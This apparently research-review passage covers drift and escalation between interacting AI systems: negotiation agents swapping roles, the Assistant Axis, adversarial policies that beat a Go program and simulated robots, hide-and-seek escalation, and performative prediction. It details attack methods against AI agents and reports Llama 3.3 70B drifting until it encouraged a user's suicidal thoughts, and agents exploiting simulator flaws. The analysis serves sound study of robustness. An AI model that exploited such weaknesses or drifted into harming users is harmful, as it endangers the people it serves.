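In the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, *echoing*, in which an agent switches to its partner's role, could cost a customer money. By contrast, nobody lost anything when the debate about uniforms turned into an exchange of thanks. The researchers paired 22 versions of a customer agent with each of three sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 configurations.

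The echoing rate counts the following three failures equally, though they varied in seriousness. In a hotel booking, the customer agent reserved a room under the name John Smith and received a confirmation. It then told the hotel's agent that Mr. Smith's reservation was complete and that the hotel looked forward to welcoming him. The reply was absurd, but the room was already booked. In a car sale, the seller asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent replied, as if it were the dealer, that it could include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the seller agreed. Echoing may have saved the customer money in this case. The failure was far more serious when a purchasing agent that needed 100,000 battery cells wrote a proposal to sell them, with a price and a delivery date.

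The rate of echoing depended mainly on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations, depending on the type of negotiation, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. The two Llama 3.1 models, which are older and much less capable than GPT-5, echoed in only about 10%. The setting also mattered. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply purchases.

Letting a model reason before it answered helped little. Models with reasoning echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% without it, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, models rarely checked whether a reply suited the agent's role. Explicit instructions did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed at about the same rate when told in its prompt that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's success.

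These percentages come from a language model, GPT-4o, which read each conversation and decided whether an agent had echoed. It agreed with human reviewers in 91% of 150 cases. On another sample, it found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38 to 46%, so the true rates may be higher. Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only conversations that ended in a deal, so their results can't show whether echoing makes a negotiation more likely to collapse.

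Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a model pays less attention to its original instructions as the conversation grows. But these deals also closed at about turn 7 or 8, and an agent could easily slip into the language of hotel staff when confirming a booking. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the agents chat for ten turns before negotiating. If length is the cause, echoing should then start early in the negotiation. The conversations with echoing also lasted only 9.6 turns on average, which left little time for a loop to develop.

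The most effective remedy was to have each agent fill in a form with two fields, one for a short description of its role and one for its message. Only the message went to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test this on the Gemini models, which could not use the form and their tools together, so the 9% excludes the model with the highest echoing rate.

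An earlier attempt failed. Every few turns, the researchers added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of its last message in the conversation history. The agents began to copy the reminder into their messages to each other, and their roles often became more confused.

### Measuring drift inside a model

Ko and Geiping, like Shekkizhar and colleagues, judged drift by the text that models produced. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in internal activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes and writes text. The study used three models with publicly available weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

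Lu and colleagues first had each model play 275 characters, from consultants and tutors to ghosts and pirates. The model answered 240 questions as each character under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers per character. They averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it had really taken on the character, which gave one long list of numbers per character. They did the same for the model answering as itself, then subtracted the average of the characters from this default. They call the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*. A model's position along it indicates how closely its current state resembles its usual helpful-assistant character.

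To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues altered the activations while the models were writing. A small push away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim that they really were the character in the prompt. A larger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Some conversations between copies of Claude end in a similar style, but Lu and colleagues did not test Claude.

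The models also moved along the axis during ordinary conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept them near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted further from the assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by *activation capping*, which pulls activations back when they go beyond the normal range along the axis and otherwise leaves them alone. This made harmful and bizarre replies less common without reducing the model's ability on other tasks. In a loop between two models, such a cap could reduce the gain for large deviations without affecting ordinary replies.

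The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its assistant character, not whether an input is unfamiliar. A model playing a pirate is far from that character, but its training data probably contained plenty of pirate stories. A model could also remain a polite assistant while answering a message unlike any in its training.

### Why the conversations drift

The models may amplify each other's small biases, an explanation of the Claude conversations that Ko and Geiping attribute to the essayist Scott Alexander (2025). If a model tends to answer warmth with slightly more warmth, a conversation between two copies of it will tend to get warmer with each reply.

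Ko and Geiping's debates partly fit this explanation, and they suggest that models may amplify each other's conversational manner more than their views. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement between the models rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. However, when two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, they settled at a level of support typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

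A second explanation is that *post-training*, the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant, mainly prepares models to serve people, so Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the customer's role is unfamiliar to models. They also argue that a human partner would usually correct an agent that switched roles, but they did not test this with human partners.

Shekkizhar and colleagues' own medical experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. People usually play the patient, just as they usually play the customer, so patient agents should also have echoed often. But only a few models echoed at all in simulated consultations, including Llama-3.1-8B (30%) and the Gemini 2.5 models (15 to 18%). The researchers suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart. That is plausible, but they would need to vary the doctor's authority within one setting to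 test it.

A third explanation is that the assistant character is too vague to be stable. Ko and Geiping cite an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist (2025), who argues that developers ask a model to play a character they have only partly described, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. Lu and colleagues likewise conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. In Gemma, they found that the main differences between characters were nearly the same with and without assistant training. The success of the two-field form also fits this explanation, because the form makes the model specify its role every time it replies.

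All three explanations could be true at once. A loosely defined character could allow the first deviation, a habit of agreeing could amplify it, and no human would be there to correct it. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Training on conversations between agents should help if unfamiliar roles are the problem, but it could worsen the drift if the agents in those conversations praise each other more and more.

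### Applying the three tests

A conversation can settle into an attractor without either model encountering or doing anything unfamiliar. Two models that alternate between "safeguard" and "protection" are just paraphrasing, and a debate that ends in polite agreement may resemble many human discussions. A full loop requires unfamiliar inputs on both sides, a change in B's behaviour, and an effect of that change on A.

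The evidence is strongest for the change in behaviour. Ko and Geiping's models behaved differently with different partners on the same topics, so the partner clearly mattered. There is much less evidence that the inputs were unfamiliar, because none of these experiments compared the messages with the models' training data.

Wang and colleagues come closest, with a measurement called *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Perplexity fell as the paraphrasing continued, even when Llama-3-8B scored text by other models. They measured how predictable each version was given the previous one, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the text became more familiar. A page that repeats a single word a thousand times is easy to predict after the first few lines, though a model may never have seen such a page in training. The last messages of a "spiritual bliss" conversation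 could likewise be predictable and unfamiliar.

Ko and Geiping's debates give a hint about whether models push each other into new behaviour. Besides the pull towards a partner, the researchers measured how far a model moved sideways from the line between the two self-play endings. This distance averaged 0.82 of the line's length, compared with 0.75 when they substituted the model's self-play ending on a different topic. Debating another model therefore produced only about 9% more sideways movement than a change of topic would. The figure was 32% for Gemini Flash and about zero for Claude Haiku. Most of these models did not end up far from where self-play could take them, although self-play endings may themselves be unlike anything in training.

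B's influence back on A is the least certain part. When Haiku debated Nemotron, GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash, its partner moved much more than Haiku did, which is closer to one-way influence than to a loop in which each model pushes the other further out. The mutual flattery between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite looks more like a loop, because each compliment prompted another. But each model might have become just as flattering if its partner had sent the same fixed compliments every time.

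A replay experiment could settle this. Researchers would record model B's messages from a conversation that drifted, then send them in the same order to a fresh copy of model A, whatever A replied. If A drifted less than before, B's responses to A's changes contributed to the original drift, and if A drifted just as far, they did not. With two open models, researchers could also track each model's position on the Assistant Axis at every turn.

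## Opponents that push each other into unfamiliar situations

In a competition, one AI system can gain by taking its opponent into situations that the opponent handles badly, whereas two chatbots can drift into exchanging compliments without either gaining anything. This can happen without anyone planning it. If training rewards a program for winning, and the program wins more often in positions that its opponent handles badly, it will learn to steer towards them.

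Ordinary play can hide such weaknesses. Suppose a program wins 95% of its games, but only 20% of those that reach one odd type of position. If normal opponents reach that position once in 10,000 games, the weakness lowers the program's overall win rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect. But an opponent that has learned to reach the position every time will win 80% of its games.

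Training through self-play can leave these weaknesses in place, even though the program also has to deal with its own tricks. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Real training can fall well short of this, partly because two sides that learn at the same time may never settle on stable strategies.

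### A blocker that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how far short self-play can fall, using simulated robots that other researchers had trained this way. In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and a human-shaped blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker could only move its own body, not tamper with the runner's program or sensor readings.

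Freezing the runner turns the game into a one-player problem, because the runner's reactions become a fixed part of the environment. The blocker then searches for whatever behaviour wins most often. It learned to drop to the ground in a contorted position rather than block, and the runner usually fell over without any contact. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the original, which did try to block.

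To check that seeing the blocker caused the runner's falls, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the fallen blocker. Against the normal blocker, the runner did worse blinded, as expected, losing 78% of games instead of 47%.

The researchers also recorded the runner's internal activations. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then calculated how probable the activations from other games were under that model. Activations from games against the new blocker were the least probable. This is more direct evidence of unfamiliarity than most studies of interacting systems provide, although the method measures the runner's internal response and not its inputs.

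Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses. A blocker that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable as those the trained blocker produced, yet it won less than 1% of games. The trained blocker had found an unfamiliar situation that the runner handled badly, which random movement hardly ever did. A developer who tested the runner only with random disturbances would have concluded that it was robust.

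The attack was weaker where the attacker had less freedom. In simulated sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. This worked very well against one opponent, which usually fell over while trying to tackle it, but less well than ordinary wrestling against two others. The attacker did much worse when both robots had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions to confuse its opponent with (15 instead of 24). Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

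This is one-way exploitation, not a full loop. It passes the first two tests because the blocker gives the runner unfamiliar inputs and changes its behaviour. But the runner fell many times during the blocker's training, so the fall is a familiar situation for the blocker.

### A flaw in a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were worse than humans at their games, so their weaknesses might have reflected a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The researchers trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query its network to predict its replies but could not access its parameters.

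One attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After researchers added a rule that prevented early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training had used. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. Searching 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker. When it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home equipment, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

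For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring. An alarm triggered by a drop in this estimate would usually have come too late.

Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but without further training it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

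### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker's results then declined until it lost all 50 games against a version that searched 32 positions per move. This supports the view that unfamiliarity had been the problem, because a little experience with rings stopped that attack. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the new version, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

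In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, to test whether KataGo's type caused the flaw. The table shows how well ring attackers did after training against each defended program.

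| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attacker exploited a weakness other than ring positions. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

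The nine-round contest comes closer to a two-way loop. Each time the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, the attacker had to adapt to unfamiliar replies. Both sides adapted during training, not within a single game. All nine rounds produced ring attacks that differed mainly in the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, so play did not keep getting stranger. A human can defend against all these variants about equally easily, but what the defender learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

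The contest made KataGo harder to beat. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the underlying cause of the flaw. A program that only plays opponents like itself is unlikely to explore positions that its usual play avoids.

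### Escalation in hide-and-seek

Two-way escalation is easier to see when both sides keep learning and the game allows many kinds of strategy. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could not move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned a point for every moment in which all of them were out of sight and lost a point when any of them was visible. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents received no reward for using objects.

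Play went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders moved boxes together and locked them in place to form shelters.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building a shelter.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
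6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

Each stage changed the problem for the other team, and the effects also came back to the team that had made the change. Seekers that had learned to chase hiders in the open now met closed shelters. They responded by using ramps to get over the walls, which made the hiders' earlier experience of shelters a poor guide. Taken as a whole, the training fits all three tests, although Baker and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar each new situation was.

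Riding a box depended on a flaw in the simulator. An agent could push itself along even when it was off the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and held on could move the box by moving itself. The researchers had expected the contest to end at the fourth stage. Agents also found other flaws, such as a way for hiders to escape the play area behind a shield of boxes. Competition thus led the agents into situations that the environment's designers had not anticipated, as well as ones the opposing team had not met.

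Escalation stopped when the useful options ran out. Baker and colleagues think this environment probably allows no more than the six stages. Fewer stages appeared when they varied the rooms and objects less between games.

### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write competitors for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A program can overwrite its opponent's instructions, copy itself or search the memory for enemies. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new programs and altered existing ones, and a selection process kept those that did best in simulated battles.

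The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Between them, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%, which suggests that each had specialized against the opponent it evolved to beat.

In another experiment, each new program had to compete against previous winners. Across 96 separate runs, the programs gradually did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. One program beat or tied with about 85% of these opponents. Programs from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards a shared attractor, but the pull was weak and only visible across many runs.

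Within each run, behaviour changed less and less as the rounds went on. A feedback loop with a gain below 1 would produce this pattern, but the experiment's design also contributed. Each new program faced all its predecessors, so the most recent predecessor made up a smaller share of the opponents each round and had less influence. Older programs also stayed frozen, whereas in a market where every company updates its agent, old opponents can change too.

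The contest could also produce cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Using up to ten predecessors as opponents, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of such cycles by 77%.

### Agents with incompatible norms

An agent can put a co-player in an unfamiliar situation without trying to beat it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* describes a cooperative game in which an agent trained through self-play scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with a partner chosen to expose its weaknesses. The agent had learned to expect that they would move around each other clockwise. The new partner followed a different convention, without sabotaging the game, and each agent blocked the other while waiting for it to move aside.

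Bargaining makes such mismatches harder to resolve, because the two sides prefer different conventions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players repeatedly choose between concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one receives 4 points and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they receive 2 points each, and if they choose differently, neither receives anything. An agent trained to maximise the total will choose Bach, which gives 5 points instead of 4, while an agent trained to avoid inequality will choose Stravinsky. Both norms are reasonable, but two agents that follow different ones can repeatedly score zero.

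Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately, then swapped partners between pairs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, agents usually still cooperated with their new partners. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same norm and sharply between agents with different norms. The agents had not learned how to respond to a partner with a different norm. The incentive to cheat can't explain the failure in the concert game, because neither player gains from a mismatch.

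In a more complex game, where agents collect coins on a grid, some agents treated a partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished the partner for it. If the partner then treated the punishment as cheating, the two could keep punishing each other. Stastny and colleagues report the misplaced punishment but do not trace whether it escalated over successive moves.

Their remedy was to give agents several acceptable norms. Before punishing a partner, an agent checks whether the partner is following another norm on the agent's own list, and if so, it picks again from that list. Cooperation improved considerably, even when only one of the two agents was flexible, and failed only when the agents' lists had no norm in common. However, a partner that accepts only its preferred norm can exploit a flexible agent, which will end up following that norm.

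### Negotiations and simulated crises between language models

Language models can also bargain badly for reasons unrelated to a loop. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies models that negotiate supply contracts with each other, each holding private information. It compares them with a theoretical benchmark in which rational negotiators agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models realised more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Some negotiations may therefore fail because the models lack skill, and a researcher would have to rule this out before attributing a failure to the partner's unfamiliar behaviour.

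The rules of a negotiation can also limit how far it drifts. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts nine small and medium-sized language models into a simulated freight market, where each model negotiates for 40 days in each role. Their counterparts are four fixed types of negotiating program, and the rules reject illegal offers and require successive offers to move in one direction. This setup can compare bargaining skill, but it leaves little room for two sides to push each other into ever stranger behaviour.

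Simulated crises give the players more freedom to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash faced each other in nuclear crises. Each model played in 14 games. Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

These rules could produce escalation without any unfamiliar input. One state was always the aggressor, and some games began with a player at a slight disadvantage. A deadline can also encourage escalation, because a player that expects to lose at turn 15 has little reason to hold back at turn 14. Nuclear crises are a common subject in history books, strategic theory and fiction, so threats and counter-threats may be familiar to a language model, and it may escalate because it has learned how such stories usually go.

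Comparisons within the tournament can't easily separate these causes. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so the scenarios could explain a difference between the two groups. The models also didn't face deadlines equally often. Gemini had them in 10 of its 14 games and Claude in 6, so if one of them escalated more often, the deadlines might be responsible.

A better test would keep the scenario and the goals fixed and change only the opponent. Researchers could have each model play against another model and against a scripted opponent that makes equally severe threats in familiar diplomatic language. If the model escalated just as much against the scripted opponent, the threats and the incentives would be enough to explain the escalation. If it escalated much more against the other model, researchers could look for unfamiliar messages that came before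 the escalation.

### Whether an arms race makes both sides more robust

An arms race could also make both sides more robust, because it gives each side experience of situations it would otherwise never meet. There is good evidence that this happens. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models that trained against a constantly improving attacker became more resistant to malicious instructions on held-out tests than models that trained against frozen attackers. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), one model plays both roles, corrupting part of its own reasoning and then learning to notice and repair the damage.

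Gleave and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained the runner against the fallen blocker. The blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. A newly trained blocker could still beat the improved runner, but it did so by lying in the way and tripping the runner instead of confusing it from a distance.

However, a runner that practised only against the fallen blocker lost its ability to deal with a normal one. Even a runner that practised against both lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, compared with 48% before that training. An arms race can therefore replace old experience instead of adding to it. The defender in the nine-round Go contest avoided this problem because its training data still included games from every earlier round. It could usually beat all the earlier attackers.

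Wider experience may also help less with new tasks than it appears to. Baker and colleagues retrained their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents did slightly better at memory and navigation tasks, and at placing boxes at marked sites, than agents without that background. But they learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though hiders had done this millions of times.

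The Core War and Go results are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of opponents. Kumar and colleagues tested their programs against existing human-written opponents that had not adapted to them. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo against attackers trained specifically to beat it. A program can improve on the first kind of test and still fail the second, because an arms race may prepare it for most situations that ordinary opponents create but leave weaknesses that a targeted search can find. Nobody tried to evolve a new attacker against the best Core War programs after those programs had stopped changing.

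*When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers further evidence that targeted attacks are difficult to overcome through training. Attackers removed some of the options available to self-play agents in poker and other games, and the agents did not recover even with more training. However, this attack is harsher than any an ordinary opponent could make, and training cannot restore the missing options.

The evidence suggests that an arms race is most likely to improve robustness when both sides keep learning, continue to train against old opponents, and face future opponents that resemble past ones. Exploitation is likely to dominate when one side stops learning while the other keeps searching for weaknesses. This is common in practice. As Gleave and colleagues point out, developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing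 the model also gives an attacker a fixed target.

Two frozen systems can still push each other into unfamiliar situations, but neither learns anything lasting from it. The manufacturer's and retailer's agents in the invented example could repeat the same exchange of longer lists and larger discounts every morning. They would learn from it only if their developers trained them on records of those conversations, and what they learned would depend on which behaviour the developers rewarded.

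## Systems that retrain on a world the others have changed

When a model starts making mistakes on new data, developers often retrain it on that data. This helps if the world changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but the model's own earlier predictions may have caused part of the change. In that case, people and other systems react to the retrained model's new predictions, and its training data are out of date as soon as it goes into use. Models that retrain in the same market or on the same road network also change each other's data.

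### A model that changes its own data

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that arise while that model is in use. The developers collect data from D(θ₀), find the parameters θ₁ that best fit those data, and release the new model. But the new model receives data from D(θ₁), so the distribution shifts as soon as it is released. Retraining again produces θ₂, which fits D(θ₁) but receives data from D(θ₂).

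This continues until the model is *performatively stable*, meaning it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. A stable model can still do harm. The bank's high rates might keep causing the defaults its model predicts. The model would then look accurate, and the bank would have no data on whether those applicants would have repaid at a lower rate.

### Why retraining settles when reactions are weak

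Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the world doesn't react too strongly. Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data, and the proof uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. The size of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far.
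- *Smoothness*, β, limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If the data move by one unit, the slope of the loss at any given θ changes by at most β. The same limit applies to a one-unit change in θ.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss looks like a steep-sided bowl with one clear lowest point. If γ is zero, it may have straight or flat stretches.

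Suppose two versions of a model differ by one unit. The data they produce then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Retraining moves each version to the lowest point of the loss on its own data, where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least γ for every unit of movement in the parameters θ, the two retrained versions differ by at most εβ/γ.

This factor is an upper limit on the loop gain. If ε is below γ/β, the factor is below 1, and every round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point, wherever it started. The distance to that point falls below 1% of its original value within seven rounds if the factor is 0.5, and within 90 rounds if it is 0.95.

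Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on a stable forecast. Suppose a website forecasts how crowded a beach will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, everyone stays at home, and otherwise everyone comes. A forecast of 1 produces an empty beach, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which fills the beach, and the next model forecasts 1 again. This is an invented version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which no stable forecast exists. The outcome's sensitivity to the forecast has no upper limit, because a tiny change in the forecast near 0.5 reverses the outcome.

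The curvature of the loss matters even when the world reacts only slightly. If the loss is a straight line, its lowest point is at one end of the permitted range. A small change in the data can tilt the line the other way and send the model to the opposite end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever for any ε above zero, however small.

A weaker kind of stability is easier to achieve. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies learners that update gradually and do nearly as well on average as the best single model in hindsight. A random choice from all the models such a learner has used is approximately stable, even if the world reacts abruptly. On the beach, this learner's forecasts would stop swinging between 0 and 1 and stay close to 0.5, but the beach would still alternate between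 full and empty as the forecasts moved just above and just below 0.5.

### Two forecasters that would each settle alone

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several learners. In one of its examples, competing navigation apps forecast travel times and recommend routes. Drivers choose their routes accordingly, and the resulting traffic becomes training data for all the apps. An app can therefore face a distribution shift even if its own developers have changed nothing.

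Two learners can be unstable together even when each would be stable alone, as in this invented example. Websites A and B estimate house prices in neighbouring districts, one district each, in percentage points above normal. Sellers look at both websites, so each extra point in a website's estimate raises prices by 0.5 points in its own district and 0.6 in the other. After every round, each website retrains to match the latest prices in its own district.

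A faulty batch of data makes A's estimate 10 points too high. If A were the only website, prices would rise by 5 points and its next estimate would be 5 points too high. The error would then shrink to 2.5 points, and then to 1.25. With both websites in use, the estimates change as follows.

| Round | A's estimate | B's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
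| 2 | 6.10 | 6.00 | 12.10 |
| 3 | 6.65 | 6.66 | 13.31 |
| 4 | 7.32 | 7.32 | 14.64 |

Each point in either estimate adds 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points to the next total, so the total grows by 10% per round. After 25 rounds, both estimates are more than 50 points above normal.

A's developers might not notice the problem. In the first round, their model's deviation halves, exactly as it would if A were alone, and it doesn't exceed its original 10 points until the eighth round. Later, each estimate is a little too low, because an estimate of 10 leads to a price of 11. The developers would see a model that slightly underestimates a rising market, and retraining it on the latest prices would look like the obvious fix.

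The direction of the errors also matters. If A's estimate is 10 points too high and B's is 10 points too low, the two effects nearly cancel, and after one round both are within 1 point of normal. A test that happened to start this way would make the pair look very stable.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point, for any number of learners. They put the influences into a table, the *reflexivity matrix*, in which each entry is an upper limit on how far one learner's model can move another's best response. For the two websites, the rows are (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). Retraining converges if the table's *spectral radius*, the factor by which deviations can multiply per round in the long run, is below 1. The two websites' table has a spectral radius of 1.1, so it does not meet the condition.

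Adding a learner can push a stable group over this limit. Suppose several websites forecast the same price, and each forecast raises that price by 0.3 points for every point it predicts. The combined factor is 0.9 with three websites and 1.2 with four, even if the fourth is no worse and no more influential than the others.

Convergence depends on the pattern of influence as well as its strength. Narang and colleagues guarantee convergence if the square root of the sum of the squared influences is below 1. If nine websites form a ring and each price depends only on the previous website's estimate, with a factor of 0.5, this number is 1.5 and the guarantee doesn't apply. The prices still converge because the spectral radius is 0.5, meaning that a deviation halves every time it moves to the next website.

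Deviations can also grow temporarily when the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose B no longer affects A's district, but each point in A's estimate now raises prices in B's district by 2 points. Each point in a website's estimate still raises prices in its own district by 0.5 points. A's error starts at 10 and halves with each retraining, while B's error goes from 0 to 20, 20, 15 and 10. This one-way error propagation fades, but B's error peaks at twice A's initial error.

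A spectral radius above 1 does not prove that a group is unstable, because the matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction. If B's estimates lowered prices in A's district by 0.6 instead of raising them, the matrix would be the same, but deviations would shrink by about 22% per round. However, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that no general guarantee can exist above 1. They construct noisy systems in which every possible learning method accumulates losses at a steady rate for a time, because no method can tell from the data early enough which of two distant stable points is the right one. The closer the spectral radius is to 1, the longer this period can last.

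The matrix is also hard to measure. To fill in one entry, a researcher would have to know how A's training would have gone if B had released a different model. Seeing both estimates rise together isn't enough, since a cut in interest rates could have raised both. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave it to future work to test whether the spectral radius predicts instability in real systems. Evidence on single learners is limited too. Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations with real credit records but had to assume how applicants would react to the bank's model.

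### From stable forecasts to chaos

In the housing example, prices follow the estimates, but *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models outcomes that move against the forecasts, which can lead to chaos. Its example is hedge funds that predict prices and trade on their predictions, where funds with more capital have more influence.

In a simple version, every fund divides its weight between two indicators. The more weight the funds together put on an indicator, the less useful it becomes. With the data Piliouras and Yu use in their simulations, the two indicators are equally useful when the first has 70% of the weight. Each fund moves weight towards the first indicator when it has less than that and away from it when it has more. A *learning rate* determines how strongly a fund reacts.

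Let p be the weight on the first indicator and n the number of funds. If every fund has an influence of 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and the same starting weight, their formula becomes:

new p/(1 − p) = old p/(1 − p) × e^((n + 1)(0.7 − p))

If four funds start with p = 0.2, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the exponent is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12.2, the new ratio is 3.05, so p rises to 0.75. This is slightly too high, so the next exponent is negative, and p falls to 0.70 and stays there.

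With fourteen funds, the first exponent is 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, and the ratio grows by a factor of about 1,800. Almost all the weight moves to the first indicator, and the funds then overcorrect in the other direction.

| Round | Weight on first indicator, 4 funds | 14 funds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 70% | 84% |
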